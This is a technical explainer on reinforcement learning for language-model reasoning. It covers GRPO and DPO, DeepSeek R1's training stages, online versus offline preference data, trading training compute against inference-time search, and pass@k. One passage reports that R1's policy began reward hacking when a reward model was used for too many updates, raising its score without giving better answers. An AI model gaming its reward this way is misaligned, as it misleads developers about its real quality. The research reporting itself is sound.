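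Wu and colleagues identified this connection in 2025 and described GRPO as preference optimisation on fresh samples. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, state it as a theorem. For whole trajectories with pass-or-fail rewards, the two gradients combine the same pairwise directions and differ only in the positive weights on those directions.

The factor √(mn)/K determines how much a problem contributes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that this factor equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO and DAPO, two popular variants of GRPO, use it differently. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation when calculating advantages, so the weight becomes mn/K², and DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero.

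| Right trajectories out of 8 | Weight in GRPO | Weight in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

GRPO gives a problem that the model solves half the time about 1.5 times as much weight as one it solves once in eight attempts, and Dr. GRPO gives it 2.3 times as much.

### Can two trajectories be enough?

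If GRPO works by contrasting right and wrong solutions, it should work with groups of two. Wu and colleagues tested this in mathematics with three small models and two training sets. When one solution was right and the other wrong, their advantages were +1 and −1. If both were right or both were wrong, the problem contributed nothing to training. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the average score of groups of 16 in 21% of the training time. For example, Qwen-7B scored 75.2% on 500 MATH problems after 2.4 hours of training with groups of two, and 75.9% after 9.3 hours with groups of 16.

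The saving from small groups is less certain on hard problems. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, a group of two trajectories includes both a right and a wrong answer 4% of the time, compared with 28% for a group of 16. Wu and colleagues argue that, for the same total number of trajectories, many small groups are at least as likely to find a right answer as a few large ones, because the policy improves between groups. But their main comparison gave the small groups only an eighth as many trajectories in total, so the argument does not apply to it.

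Other sources recommend larger groups in some cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises using two trajectories when the model solves 30–70% of the problems, and more when it solves under 10%. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. The models learned the most from each problem with the largest groups, but smaller groups worked better when compute was limited. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) argues against using one group size for every problem, because eight attempts can be too many for an easy problem and too few to solve a hard one.

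### What the equivalence leaves out

DPO reduces a pair's weight as the policy learns to rank it correctly. GRPO gives every pair in a group the same weight and keeps training on the problem as long as the policy still writes both right and wrong solutions. A model can rank a stored pair correctly and still fail half its new attempts at the problem. The policy would then learn little more from that pair under DPO, but GRPO would give the problem its highest weight.

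The theorem also assumes no clipping, which holds for the first update on a batch, when the policy being trained is still the one that generated the trajectories and every ratio ρₜ is 1. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) omits clipping from its analysis for this reason. Later updates on the same batch can be clipped. The usual form of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each trajectory, so each token in a 10,000-token failure gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token failure.

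Truong and colleagues' own results show that these details can matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that plans its work and uses tools such as web search.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | GAIA (tasks for AI assistants) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 17.2% |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents | 40.0% | 33.1% |
| DPO with comparisons between matching steps | 43.3% | 36.2% |
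| The same, with more weight on pairs the policy ranks badly | 50.0% | 41.7% |

Whole-trajectory DPO did much worse than Flow-GRPO. Stale data cannot explain the gap, because Truong and colleagues built the DPO pairs from the current policy's own trajectories. DPO may have done worse because it used only the best and worst of four trajectories, with a ranking that also took tool calls and length into account. The last two rows support the earlier finding that step comparisons help when trajectories are long. Truong and colleagues recommend DPO partly because it avoids repeated sampling, but their method draws four new trajectories for every question.

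### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. Its reward added an accuracy score from the outcome check to a format score for putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning partly because human solutions often leave out checking and reflection. Each update used 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, so the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 updates.

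R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it did not learn to reason from nothing. In DeepSeek's early experiments, base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on AIME, and their solutions grew longer but became repetitive.

The company then trained R1 in four stages.

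| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | SFT on several thousand conversational solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
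| R1, stage 4 | Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero generated the solutions used in the first stage, and people and another model rewrote them in a more natural style. For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled from the second-stage model, kept about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, and added 200,000 examples on other subjects. The finished model solved less than one more AIME problem than R1-Zero. The extra stages mainly made it better at following instructions and holding a conversation.

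R1's training did use preferences, but not through DPO. A program can't check whether a chat response is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two responses in each pair four times, in random order, and the company kept only pairs with a clear winner. R1's training used this reward model in only the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in stage 4. When it was used for more updates, the policy began reward hacking, or raising its score without giving better answers.

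DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs) and given up on them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also expected the policy to exploit any learned PRM, and retraining the PRM would have taken extra resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why they dropped tree search too. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, and limiting how far the search expanded each point could trap it in mediocre solutions. The value model needed to guide the search was also hard to train. DeepSeek did not conclude that these methods cannot work. Guan and colleagues got strong results from tree search with much smaller models, but they could check each step by running code.

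For a smaller model, copying a strong teacher can work better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

DeepSeek's results don't show how much fresh trajectories matter, because R1-Zero also differs from earlier preference-trained models in size, data and loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect by keeping the DPO loss and changing how often the model wrote new solutions. In the offline version, the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote all the solutions before training. In the online version, the model being trained wrote new ones for every update. In the semi-online versions, a copy of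 that model wrote them, and the copy was refreshed every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

For each mathematics problem, they paired a random right solution with a random wrong one, skipping the problem if the solutions were all right or all wrong. For chat, they paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. They also trained a model with GRPO, without dividing the advantages by the standard deviation.

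| Training | MATH, 500 problems | NuminaMath | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | not run | not run | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% |

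Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on the MATH problems, and refreshing the solutions added up to five more. The standard errors on that test are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the differences among the semi-online and online methods could easily be due to chance. Refreshing mattered much more in chat than in mathematics. Choosing DPO or GRPO made little difference in either, as one would expect from their shared gradient.

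This is good evidence that the solutions need to be recent, though not brand new. DeepSeek's training was not fully online either. The policy generated 8,192 solutions at a time, which DeepSeek split into 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy had been updated 15 times since generating them. For R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which leaves almost every ratio unclipped. A lower value had cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives some theoretical support for using older data. It derives a close relative of GRPO without assuming that the training data came from any particular policy.

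The experiment covers one 8-billion-parameter model that doesn't write very long solutions. Larger models or longer solutions could tolerate more or less delay.

Fresh samples may also make some fixes for DPO unnecessary. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from the supervised term that Pang and colleagues had found essential, and the probability of their chosen solutions did not fall much in the first place. They also saw no substantial change when they used every pair of right and wrong solutions in a group instead of one random pair. *GroupDPO*, by contrast, reports that offline training improved as the groups grew from two to eight solutions, then levelled off. Extra pairs may matter more offline because the model never gets new ones.

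In mathematics, online training could suddenly make solutions very short and less accurate, particularly when the reference model stayed fixed. The model's choice of next token also became much less varied with every method that used fresh solutions. Lanchantin and colleagues could not tell whether offline DPO has the same effect, because they measured variety only on the training solutions, which for offline DPO came from the original model.

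### Why stored pairs go stale

Stored trajectories, like step values, go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the pens model learns early in training that 2 pounds buys three pens, not one. It stops writing the single-price solution but still sometimes rounds 2 ÷ 3 to 0.70. The stored pairs may contain many single-price solutions and few rounding ones, so most of the training targets a mistake the model no longer makes. Lowering the probability of text that is already unlikely also risks the squeezing effect. Fresh samples would contain the rounding mistake about as often as the model currently makes it.

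The policy gradient has a stricter requirement, because it is an average over the current policy's trajectories. Trainers can correct for old data by multiplying each trajectory's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, but this ratio can be extreme for a long solution. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% less likely, the ratio is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the trajectory hardly counts. If each has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000, and that one trajectory could dominate the batch. PPO avoids this by applying the ratio token by token and clipping it, so the correction works only while the old and new policies are still close.

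DPO doesn't need fresh responses from the model being trained. The responses can even come from another model, which Lanchantin and colleagues list as one of DPO's advantages. But the loss on old pairs can keep falling while the model's new attempts get no better.

### Olmo 3 keeps both

Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, and report gains at each stage. They argue that the preference pairs take the model beyond what imitation can teach and prepare it for reinforcement learning. After releasing Olmo 3, they continued the reinforcement learning to make Olmo 3.1 Think, whose 32-billion-parameter version scores 78.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.9% for Qwen3 32B.

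The model improved at each stage, from supervised fine-tuning to DPO to reinforcement learning. These gains do not show that the final model needed DPO, since a longer run of reinforcement learning straight after supervised fine-tuning might have done as well. R1 reached a similar level on AIME 2024 without a DPO stage, but its base model was about 20 times larger.

Running DPO first may help GRPO, which needs groups that mix right and wrong answers. If DPO raises the success rate on hard problems, more groups will have that mix. DPO can also teach habits that an outcome check does not measure. Olmo 3's developers trained the version that answers without long reasoning on preference pairs that favour concise responses, and it stayed concise through the later reinforcement learning.

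*AMIR-GRPO* (2026) combines the two methods in a single stage by adding a DPO-style preference signal to GRPO. Combining the losses does not always help. Lanchantin and colleagues added the GRPO loss to a group version of DPO and found no substantial difference.

### When each is the better choice

Training on stored pairs takes less computation. The model or its teachers can generate the pairs in advance, on as many machines as are available, and developers can reuse them for many training runs. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that R1's method takes substantial computing resources, and Jiao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs took more than twice as long as their DPO runs to reach the same accuracy. Semi-online DPO is a good compromise because each update needs only two solutions per problem in memory, and the model can generate the solutions for the next 10 or 100 updates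 in parallel.

Reinforcement learning is the stronger choice when outcomes can be checked quickly and reliably, as in most competition mathematics. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because slow checks make every round take longer, and R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 on those tasks. For tasks with no reliable reward, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred reinforcement learning updates. Preference pairs don't require known correct answers, as Olmo 3's unchecked pairs show.

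Developers who want a model to be good at both chat and mathematics should train it on both. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat, the MATH score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both gave 57.3% on MATH and a chat win rate of 65.6%, about as good as training for each separately.

A model that cannot yet solve the problems gets no signal from its own attempts, so it learns more from a stronger model's solutions or from existing preference pairs. Once it solves some of the problems, its own recent mistakes are better training material, and the stored pairs become less useful with every update as the policy moves further from the data.

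## How much computation does training take over from inference?

Generating trajectories, running rollouts and training the model all use computation in advance, but the model should then need less computation for each question it answers. Jiao and colleagues' offline simulation applies this idea by doing the work of a search once, on training problems, and storing the result in the model's weights.

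Suppose a developer samples K trajectories from the original policy for each new question and picks an answer by vote or score. Training has taken over that search if a single trajectory from the trained policy is at least as accurate on new questions. In the pens problem, the trained model would then write the sound solution on its first attempt, without a vote, and would do the same for 15 pens.

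A search works on whatever question the customer asks, but training helps with a new question only if what the model learned from the training problems carries over to it.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

The idea of storing a search in a neural network comes from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version expert iteration. The "expert" is a tree search, which plays well but slowly. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move in a single pass. The loop runs as follows:

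1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it explored each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict those records.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's searches, which makes the expert stronger, and the loop starts again.

Anthony and colleagues tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of stones. They first trained a network to copy a plain search that simulated 10,000 games before each move. If n(s, a) of the n(s) simulations from position s went through move a, the network minimised

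−Σₐ (n(s, a)/n(s)) · log π(a | s)

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, except that the target is a distribution over moves instead of a single move. If the search divided its simulations 60 to 35 between two moves, the network learns that the choice between them hardly matters. A network trained only on the chosen moves was 50 points weaker on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

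After training on about 400,000 positions, the network played without any search and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. That is too few games to show that the network was stronger, but it was clearly about as strong. One pass through the network replaced 10,000 simulated games. Anthony and colleagues note that an earlier project had less success copying a search for Atari video games. Its network played much worse than the search, even after training on 800,000 recorded moves.

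They then put the network back into the search. The guided search beat the plain search in 97% of games, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The network made each search take about twice as long, so guidance improved play far more than using the same time for extra simulations. But the strongest player still used both the network and search.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, ran a similar loop on a much larger scale. Their program AlphaZero has a network that gives each move a probability, p, and predicts the result of the game, v. Training minimises

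(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, π is the search's distribution over moves, and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term copies the search into the network. Most of the hardware went into producing games for the network to learn from: 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips played the games, and 64 second-generation chips trained the networks.

Training made AlphaZero's search far more selective, but it still needed to search when it played. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and it lost none of their 100 games. Its play improved more than Stockfish's when both had more time per move.

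Even after training, a network can play far worse alone than with search. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, repeatedly played games using its network with a search, then trained the network on those games (Google DeepMind, 2017). The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. At those ratings, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

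### The exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training replaces. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play one another. On a 9×9 board, Jones also varied the size of the search during play from 1 position to 512, and looked for the combinations of training and search that reached each level of strength with the least computation.

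Ten times as much training cut the search needed by a factor of about fifteen. A player that needed to search 512 positions per move would need about 34 with ten times the training, and two or three with a hundred times. Training can't reduce the search below one position per move, at which point the network plays without looking ahead.

The rate relates multiples of computation rather than absolute amounts. Suppose a network takes a million units of computation to train and 15 units per move to run with its search. Training it with ten times as much computation takes another 9 million units and saves 14 units per move, so total computation is lower after about 640,000 moves. The result surprised Jones, who had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while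 training has to improve play across all of them.

The rate also implies how a developer should divide a budget. Let C be the training computation, Q the number of moves the player will ever make, and s(C) the search needed per move. A factor of 15 for every factor of 10 means that s(C) is proportional to C^(−1.18). The total, C + Q · s(C), is lowest when

C = 1.18 · Q · s(C)

Training should therefore take slightly more computation than all the later searches together. Solving for C shows that it should grow roughly as Q^0.46, so with a hundred times as many moves, training should take about eight times as much computation.

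Hex is an easy case for replacing inference computation with training computation, because the rules never change, every finished game has a clear winner, and the positions in training resemble those in play. Jones's training also included a search of 64 positions for every move of the training games, so much of the computation counted as training was search done before play.

More training can also reduce the computation language models need at inference. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 saved during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each version received school mathematics problems with a faulty solution, followed by the word "Wait" to prompt further reasoning. Versions with more pre-training needed less computation at inference to solve a given number of problems. This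 result concerns pre-training, which uses far more computation than the methods in the earlier sections, so it doesn't show how much inference computation a given amount of training with those methods would replace.

### Counting the operations

The number of questions a model must answer before its training pays for itself is

break-even queries = training cost / saving per query

By the usual estimate, which *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* also uses, a model with N parameters performs 2N operations for each token it generates and 6N for each token it trains on. Generating a token takes one forward pass through the network, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training adds a backward pass to compute the gradient, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

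Here is an invented training run for a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems.

| Stage | Tokens | Operations per token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 16 trajectories of 500 tokens per problem | 80 million | 2N | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Run 100 rollouts of 300 tokens per problem | 300 million | 2N | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Train with DPO on 50,000 pairs | 50 million | 6N | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Run the reference model on the same pairs | 50 million | 2N | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ |
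| Total | | | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ |

Before training, the model answers each question by writing 16 solutions of 500 tokens and taking a vote, which takes 1.12 × 10¹⁴ operations. After training, it writes one solution, which takes 7 × 10¹². This saves 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations per query, so the savings equal the computation used in training after about 77,000 queries. A popular chatbot would get that many questions very quickly. A research group that only wants to test its model on a few thousand problems would use less computation by skipping the training and voting over 16 solutions.

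The size of the model makes no difference to this answer, because N multiplies both the cost and the saving. Other choices do:

| Change to the example | Break-even queries |
|---|---|
| None | 77,000 |
| Rollouts for 10% of problems, with a PRM to score the rest | 55,000 |
| The trained model still needs a vote of 4 to match the old vote of 16 | 97,000 |
| The old search was a vote of 4, not 16 | 387,000 |

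The PRM row assumes that the PRM is as large as the policy, is trained on the trajectories from the problems with rollouts, and then processes all 160,000 trajectories once. The total still falls, because rollouts make up more than half of the original computation.

Of the computation used in training, the part spent on sampling trajectories is recovered soonest. Sampling takes about as much computation per training problem as the old search takes per query, so this computation is recovered after roughly as many queries as there are training problems. Replacing a long search can therefore save a lot of computation. The tree search in *Chain of Preference Optimization* took about 57 times as long as generating a single solution, but its training pairs came from at most 200 questions per dataset. The time spent on those searches would be recovered after about 200 further questions, not counting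 the DPO training.

The estimate leaves out failed training runs, which can easily double the computation, and the extra computation that attention needs on long texts. It also counts operations rather than money or waiting time. A data centre can generate 16 solutions in parallel, so a customer may wait little longer for a vote among them than for one solution of the same length.

The most important assumption is that the trained model's single answer is as accurate as a vote among the original model's answers. If it is less accurate, part of the saving in computation comes from a loss of quality, and if it is more accurate, comparing only computation understates the benefit. Sometimes no number of votes would match the trained model, because a vote fails whenever the original model's most common answer is wrong.

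### Long trajectories use up the saving

Reinforcement learning tends to make solutions longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although it had no long solutions to copy. Its reward did not penalise length, so training could reinforce any extra checking that made a right answer more likely. GRPO's usual averaging over each solution's tokens may add to the effect, because it penalises each token of a long wrong solution less than each token of a short one.

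In the example above, one solution of 8,000 tokens costs 1.12 × 10¹⁴ operations, exactly as much as 16 solutions of 500 tokens. The saving is zero, and the training never breaks even. In general, replacing K solutions of length L with K′ solutions of length L′ saves

2N(KL − K′L′)

operations, which is negative if the new solutions are long enough. The customer also waits longer, because the model has to write the 8,000 tokens one after another.

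A long solution often includes a search, in which the model tries a method, notices a problem and goes back. The later parts of the solution can use everything before them, an advantage over sixteen separate attempts, which share no information. For a model that writes such solutions, training has changed how it searches more than how much it searches, and the developer gets higher accuracy rather than a lower cost per question.

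More training doesn't remove the benefit of thinking longer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1's accuracy improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The s1 model also became more accurate when the software made it continue past the point where it first tried to stop. AlphaZero showed the same pattern in board games, so it would be surprising if language models soon stopped benefiting from inference-time computation.

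The supply of training computation sets another limit. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expected the computation used for reasoning training to grow very quickly at first, then slow to the growth rate of training computation as a whole, about fourfold a year. At the trade-off rate in Hex, four times the training would replace about five times the search. There is no good reason to expect language models to follow that rate closely, but as a rough guide, it suggests that a year's growth in training could offset a fivefold increase in the length of solutions, not a fiftyfold one.

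### Recovering the saving

One way to shorten solutions is to train on preferences between correct ones. For each problem, the developer takes a short and a long trajectory that both pass the outcome check, and labels the short one as chosen and the long one as rejected. Jiao and colleagues' product of step scores and Olmo 3's pairs for concise responses already tend to favor shorter solutions.

This training also has a break-even point. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model writes an average of 8,000 tokens per solution before this training. The developer samples eight solutions to each of 10,000 problems and, for each problem, pairs a chosen solution of 5,000 tokens with a rejected one of 11,000. Sampling takes 9.0 × 10¹⁸ operations, and DPO with its reference pass takes the same number again. If the average solution falls to 5,000 tokens, each query saves 4.2 × 10¹³ operations, and the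 total saving matches the computation used for sampling and DPO after about 430,000 queries.

In such pairs, the rejected solution is always the longer one, so training may make the model less likely to do the careful checking that made the long solution succeed. Short correct solutions are also easiest to find for easy problems, so the model may learn to be brief even on hard problems that need longer solutions.

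In reinforcement learning, the developer can penalize tokens instead. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer minus 0.00002 per token. Using 8,000 tokens rather than 3,000 then reduces the reward by 0.10, so the extra length is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. It is worthwhile on a problem where the chance would go from 30% to 60%, but not on one that the model already solves 95% of the time with 3,000 tokens, because the chance can rise by at most five points. A fixed penalty therefore shortens solutions to easy problems most, as long as the model can tell which problems are easy.

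In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal vector back into itself after each pass instead of drawing a token. Each pass still takes about 2N operations, so this saves computation only if the model needs fewer passes. If one vector could replace four tokens, 8,000 passes would become 2,000. But a person or an ordinary PRM can't read a vector to mark it as a step, so only the outcome check would work as before. The developer would also need another way to get varied trajectories from the same problem, because there would be no random choice of tokens between the vectors.

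### Whether the search was worth replacing

All these savings assume that the original search improved the answers, which it may not have. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied beam search, which generates several candidates for the next step, scores them, keeps the best few and repeats. If the scores are noisy, a search over many candidates will often keep a bad one that happened to score well.

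They model a candidate's score as its true quality plus random noise of size σ. Let Δ be the difference in quality between one correct candidate and the incorrect ones. Among n candidates, luck raises the best incorrect score by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), while the correct candidate gets no such help on average. Setting that bonus equal to Δ gives the largest number of candidates at which they expect the search to help:

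n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit is two or three candidates if the difference in quality is as large as the noise, about eight if it is twice as large, and about 91 if it is three times as large. The formula is deliberately conservative, since a real search often has several correct candidates and keeps more than one.

Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They compared answers generated without selection to answers from a search that scored 16 candidates at every step.

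| Model | No selection | Change when scored by the model's own confidence | Change when scored by a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | −3.9 | +8.9 |

A developer using the model's own confidence to guide the search could stop searching and save nearly all the computation without any training, so it would be wrong to credit that saving to a later round of DPO. When the PRM guides the search, training would have to add 3 to 9 points before one trajectory could replace the search. Training has an advantage here because it can use the known answers to identify solutions that scored well only by luck.

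The comparison also depends on how well the search is tuned. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, repeated an earlier study in which giving a model hints had seemed to work much better than plain repeated sampling. The advantage largely disappeared when they made the plain sampling more varied. A trained model can likewise seem to save more computation than it does if the search it replaces was drawing near-copies of one solution.

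### Choosing between more training and more search

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of how to divide computation between training and inference. It compared a PaLM 2 model that used extra computation on each question with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The smaller model either searched with a PRM or revised its own answers.

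To make the comparison fair, both models had the same total budget for pre-training and use. If each trains on X tokens and normally generates Y tokens over its lifetime, the larger model costs 14(6NX + 2NY) operations. The smaller one can therefore use m times the normal computation per question, where

6NX + m · 2NY = 14(6NX + 2NY), so m = 14 + 39X/Y

Within the compute budget, the smaller model can use about 400 times its normal computation per question if it generates a tenth as many tokens as it trained on, but only 18 times if it generates ten times as many as it trained on.

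The results followed this arithmetic, but they also depended on difficulty. Extra computation per question was often better than a larger model when the models were used lightly. Under heavy use, it was still better on easy questions, but the larger model was better on hard ones. Extra computation per question helped very little on the hardest questions. Snell and colleagues also found that choosing the method by difficulty could match best-of-N sampling with about a quarter of the computation. They did not count the computation needed to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

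These results are now mainly of historical interest. The PaLM 2 models needed special fine-tuning before they could revise their answers usefully, which current reasoning models do routinely. The results also compare extra inference computation with a larger model, rather than with reinforcement learning on the same model. The effect of usage on the computation budget still holds, because it follows from counting operations and doesn't depend on PaLM 2.

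Theory partly supports the result about difficulty. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a simple statistical model that learns from training examples, draws k answers to a new question, and has a judge that may be imperfect select one. If the judge always picks the best answer, the error falls in proportion to 1/k², so doubling the samples cuts it to a quarter. If the judge is bad enough, the error starts to rise again beyond some number of samples, much as in beam search. They identify conditions under which extra samples reduce the error more than extra training data would, and show that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

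The analysis uses linear regression, which is very different from a language model writing a proof. But Halder and Pehlevan also found a best number of samples in tests with small language models on GSM8K, so the general pattern seems to carry over to language models, though the exact rates are unlikely to.

### Training for a search that will still happen

If the developer plans to keep searching at inference, the best training may differ from ordinary training, which raises the chance that a single trajectory is right. When the model makes 64 attempts and an outcome check can pick out a right one, raising that chance from 50% to 90% on an easy problem barely helps, because at least one attempt was already almost certain to succeed. On a hard problem, raising it from 0.1% to 1% increases the chance of at least one success from 6% to 47%.

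Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, change the training loss to reflect this. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Supervised fine-tuning on the logarithm of that quantity gives the usual gradient multiplied by

w = n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

For n = 64, the weight is 0.97 when p is 0.001, 0.72 when p is 0.01, and 0.008 when p is 0.1. Training on a problem therefore nearly stops long before the model can solve it reliably in one attempt. Calculating the weight needs only p, so it adds almost no computation to training.

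They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on MATH with this loss for several values of n. The table gives the share of test problems with at least one right answer.

| Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 37.9% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| For 4 attempts | 15.2% | 39.9% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| For 16 attempts | 14.5% | 40.3% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| For 64 attempts | 13.5% | 38.7% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

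The model trained with the new loss for 16 attempts solved as many problems with 32 attempts as the ordinary model did with 64, but it scored about one point lower on a single attempt. The model trained for 64 attempts scored more than two points lower on a single attempt, though the standard errors for single-attempt scores are around 1.6.

These models trained on final answers alone, without written reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about long trajectories. In a separate test, Ousherovitch and Tewari included the solutions and adapted the loss to majority voting. With a majority vote over 64 answers, ordinary fine-tuning scored 23.9% and the best adapted version scored 26.2%, with no loss of single-attempt accuracy. The gain is only slightly larger than the standard error, and voting added just two points to the ordinary model's score, so the benefit from search was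 small to begin with.

Labiad and colleagues instead train a second model, with 7 billion parameters, to direct the search. It reads the problem and writes up to ten hints, such as a suggestion to draw a tree diagram of the possible outcomes. A 32-billion-parameter model, which stays fixed during training, then writes solutions based on the hints. Reinforcement learning rewards the small model when those solutions succeed.

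The test used 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed in all of 128 earlier attempts. Given 128 new attempts at each, it solved 19.0% of them at least once without hints and 39.2% with hints from the trained small model. Those hints worked better than hints from an untrained 32-billion-parameter model, and they also helped a 70-billion-parameter model from another family that had played no part in the training. The method suits a developer who can use a large model but cannot train it. The hints add to the computation per question, because the large model still makes 128 attempts, but it solves about twice as many problems.

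## Does training add reasoning ability or make existing ability more reliable?

As Labiad and colleagues' hint experiment showed, a model can solve a problem after 128 failures simply by making more attempts. So when a trained model solves a problem that the original model failed, it may have learned something new, or it may now often write a solution that the original model would have written once in a few hundred attempts.

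If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the search results it stores are ones that a long enough search with the original model would have found. If training adds ability, it also stores solutions that such a search would not have found.

### What pass@k measures

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1.

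Suppose a test consists of the pens problem and a hard geometry problem. Training raises the success rate on the pens problem from 25% to 95%, but lowers it on the geometry problem from 2% to 0.05%.

| | Pens | Geometry | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 2% | 13.5% | 63% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.05% | 47.5% | 50% | 56% |

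Training more than triples accuracy on a single attempt, but the original model solves more than the trained model when each gets 16 attempts, and it almost always solves both problems with 256. If training had instead raised the success rate on the geometry problem from 0.001% to 5%, average pass@256 would have risen from about 50% to 100%. A rise in pass@k at large k is therefore evidence that training added ability, while a fall means that training made some solutions harder to find.

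### Base models catch up

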